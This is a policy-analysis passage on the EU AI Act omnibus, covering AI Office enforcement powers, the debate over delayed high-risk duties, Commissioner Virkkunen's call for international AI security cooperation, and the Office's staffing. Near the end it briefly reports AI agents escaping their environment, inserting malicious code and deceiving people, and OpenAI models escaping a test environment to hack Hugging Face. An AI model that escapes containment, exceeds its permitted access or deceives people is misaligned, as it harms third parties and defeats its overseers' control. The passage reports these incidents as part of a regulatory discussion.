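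The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models also began on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that morning. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story from two days earlier (McNeil, 2026), described the Commission's new powers to interview companies' staff during investigations, fine companies and cut off their access to the EU market. The Commission had also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the industry.

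The Commission's November bill would have left the details of the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises to a later implementing act, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the regulation. During an inspection, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, these powers are for now mostly used to enforce the bans and the transparency rules.

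### The case against the omnibus

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems. She called the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. She is largely right about the high-risk duties, because a company that found them too heavy in 2025 will find most of them just as heavy in December 2027. The exceptions are machinery, the relief for smaller firms and any duplicate duties the Commission removes for other products.

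Trade unionists and consumer groups thought the law gave away too much. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, described a warehouse forklift whose AI system, meant to brake before a collision, fails to recognise a person. No record exists to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They objected that the Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI safeguards into machinery law, and that the AI Act standards manufacturers can follow in the meantime cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also feared that a narrower definition of a "safety component" could one day exclude AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

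The current text gives some protection against that last danger, since a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The wait for machinery is no longer than for other Annex I products, whose high-risk duties start on the same day in August 2028. But those duties are already written, while the machinery rules depend on the Commission finishing a document on time. The Commission missed its deadline for the high-risk guidelines, so the unions' distrust is understandable.

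The most serious objection is that the delay gives companies 16 more months to put hiring, credit-scoring or education software on the market without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Under the rule on existing systems, some of that software may never have to meet them. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to people affected by a faulty system, but they mostly help after the harm is done, while the high-risk requirements are meant to make companies test for such harm before the first sale.

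Supporters replied that the original date would not have protected people very well either. According to the law's preamble, missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities threatened the duties' effective start, and a rule does little for a rejected job applicant if there is no authority to enforce it. CCIA Europe considered the delay necessary, and the telecoms associations called the proposal "a positive first step". EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* carried a statement by Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, who said on behalf of the Council presidency that the law provided "greater legal certainty". Parliament stressed that the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach remained in place.

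These replies justify some delay, though they are less convincing on the rule for existing systems. Late standards are a reason to give a company more time to comply, but they do not explain why a product it launches during that time should be permanently exempt. Lawmakers could have moved the duties to December 2027 and left the cut-off for existing systems at August 2026, although companies would then have had to prepare new products for standards that did not exist when they designed them.

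### Virkkunen's pledge and the AI Office's staff

By early October 2026, Pollet and Haeck were also reporting on Virkkunen's push for an international agreement on AI security. According to Uuk's summary of their story, she pledged at the RAID Conference to keep seeking one despite American resistance. She acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because of its effect on innovation, but said that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Donald Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", while the EU supported a Finnish and Norwegian plan, signed by 20 more countries, to create an international monitor for AI safety.

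Virkkunen pointed to cases from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She said talks were under way in forums such as the G7, called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, and promised that the EU would keep enforcing its own rules. In June 2025 Pollet and Haeck had quoted her as open to postponing some of those rules. The two positions are compatible because the omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but did not change the rules for the most advanced models.

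Those rules have still proved difficult to enforce. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times, whose article Uuk also summarises, found that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The German MEP Axel Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that such incidents had become the first test of the new powers.

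The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counted 36 in its evaluation unit in July, and Satariano and Kang put its AI safety unit at about 40. McNeil reported an expansion by 38 people. This matches the Commission's 2025 estimate of 53 posts, with 15 filled by staff moved from other work and 38 new. These figures may include some of the same people. Eight think tanks asked in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech report. Parliament and the Council added a sentence to the Act entitling the office to "adequate resources", but they set no number and made the resources subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.
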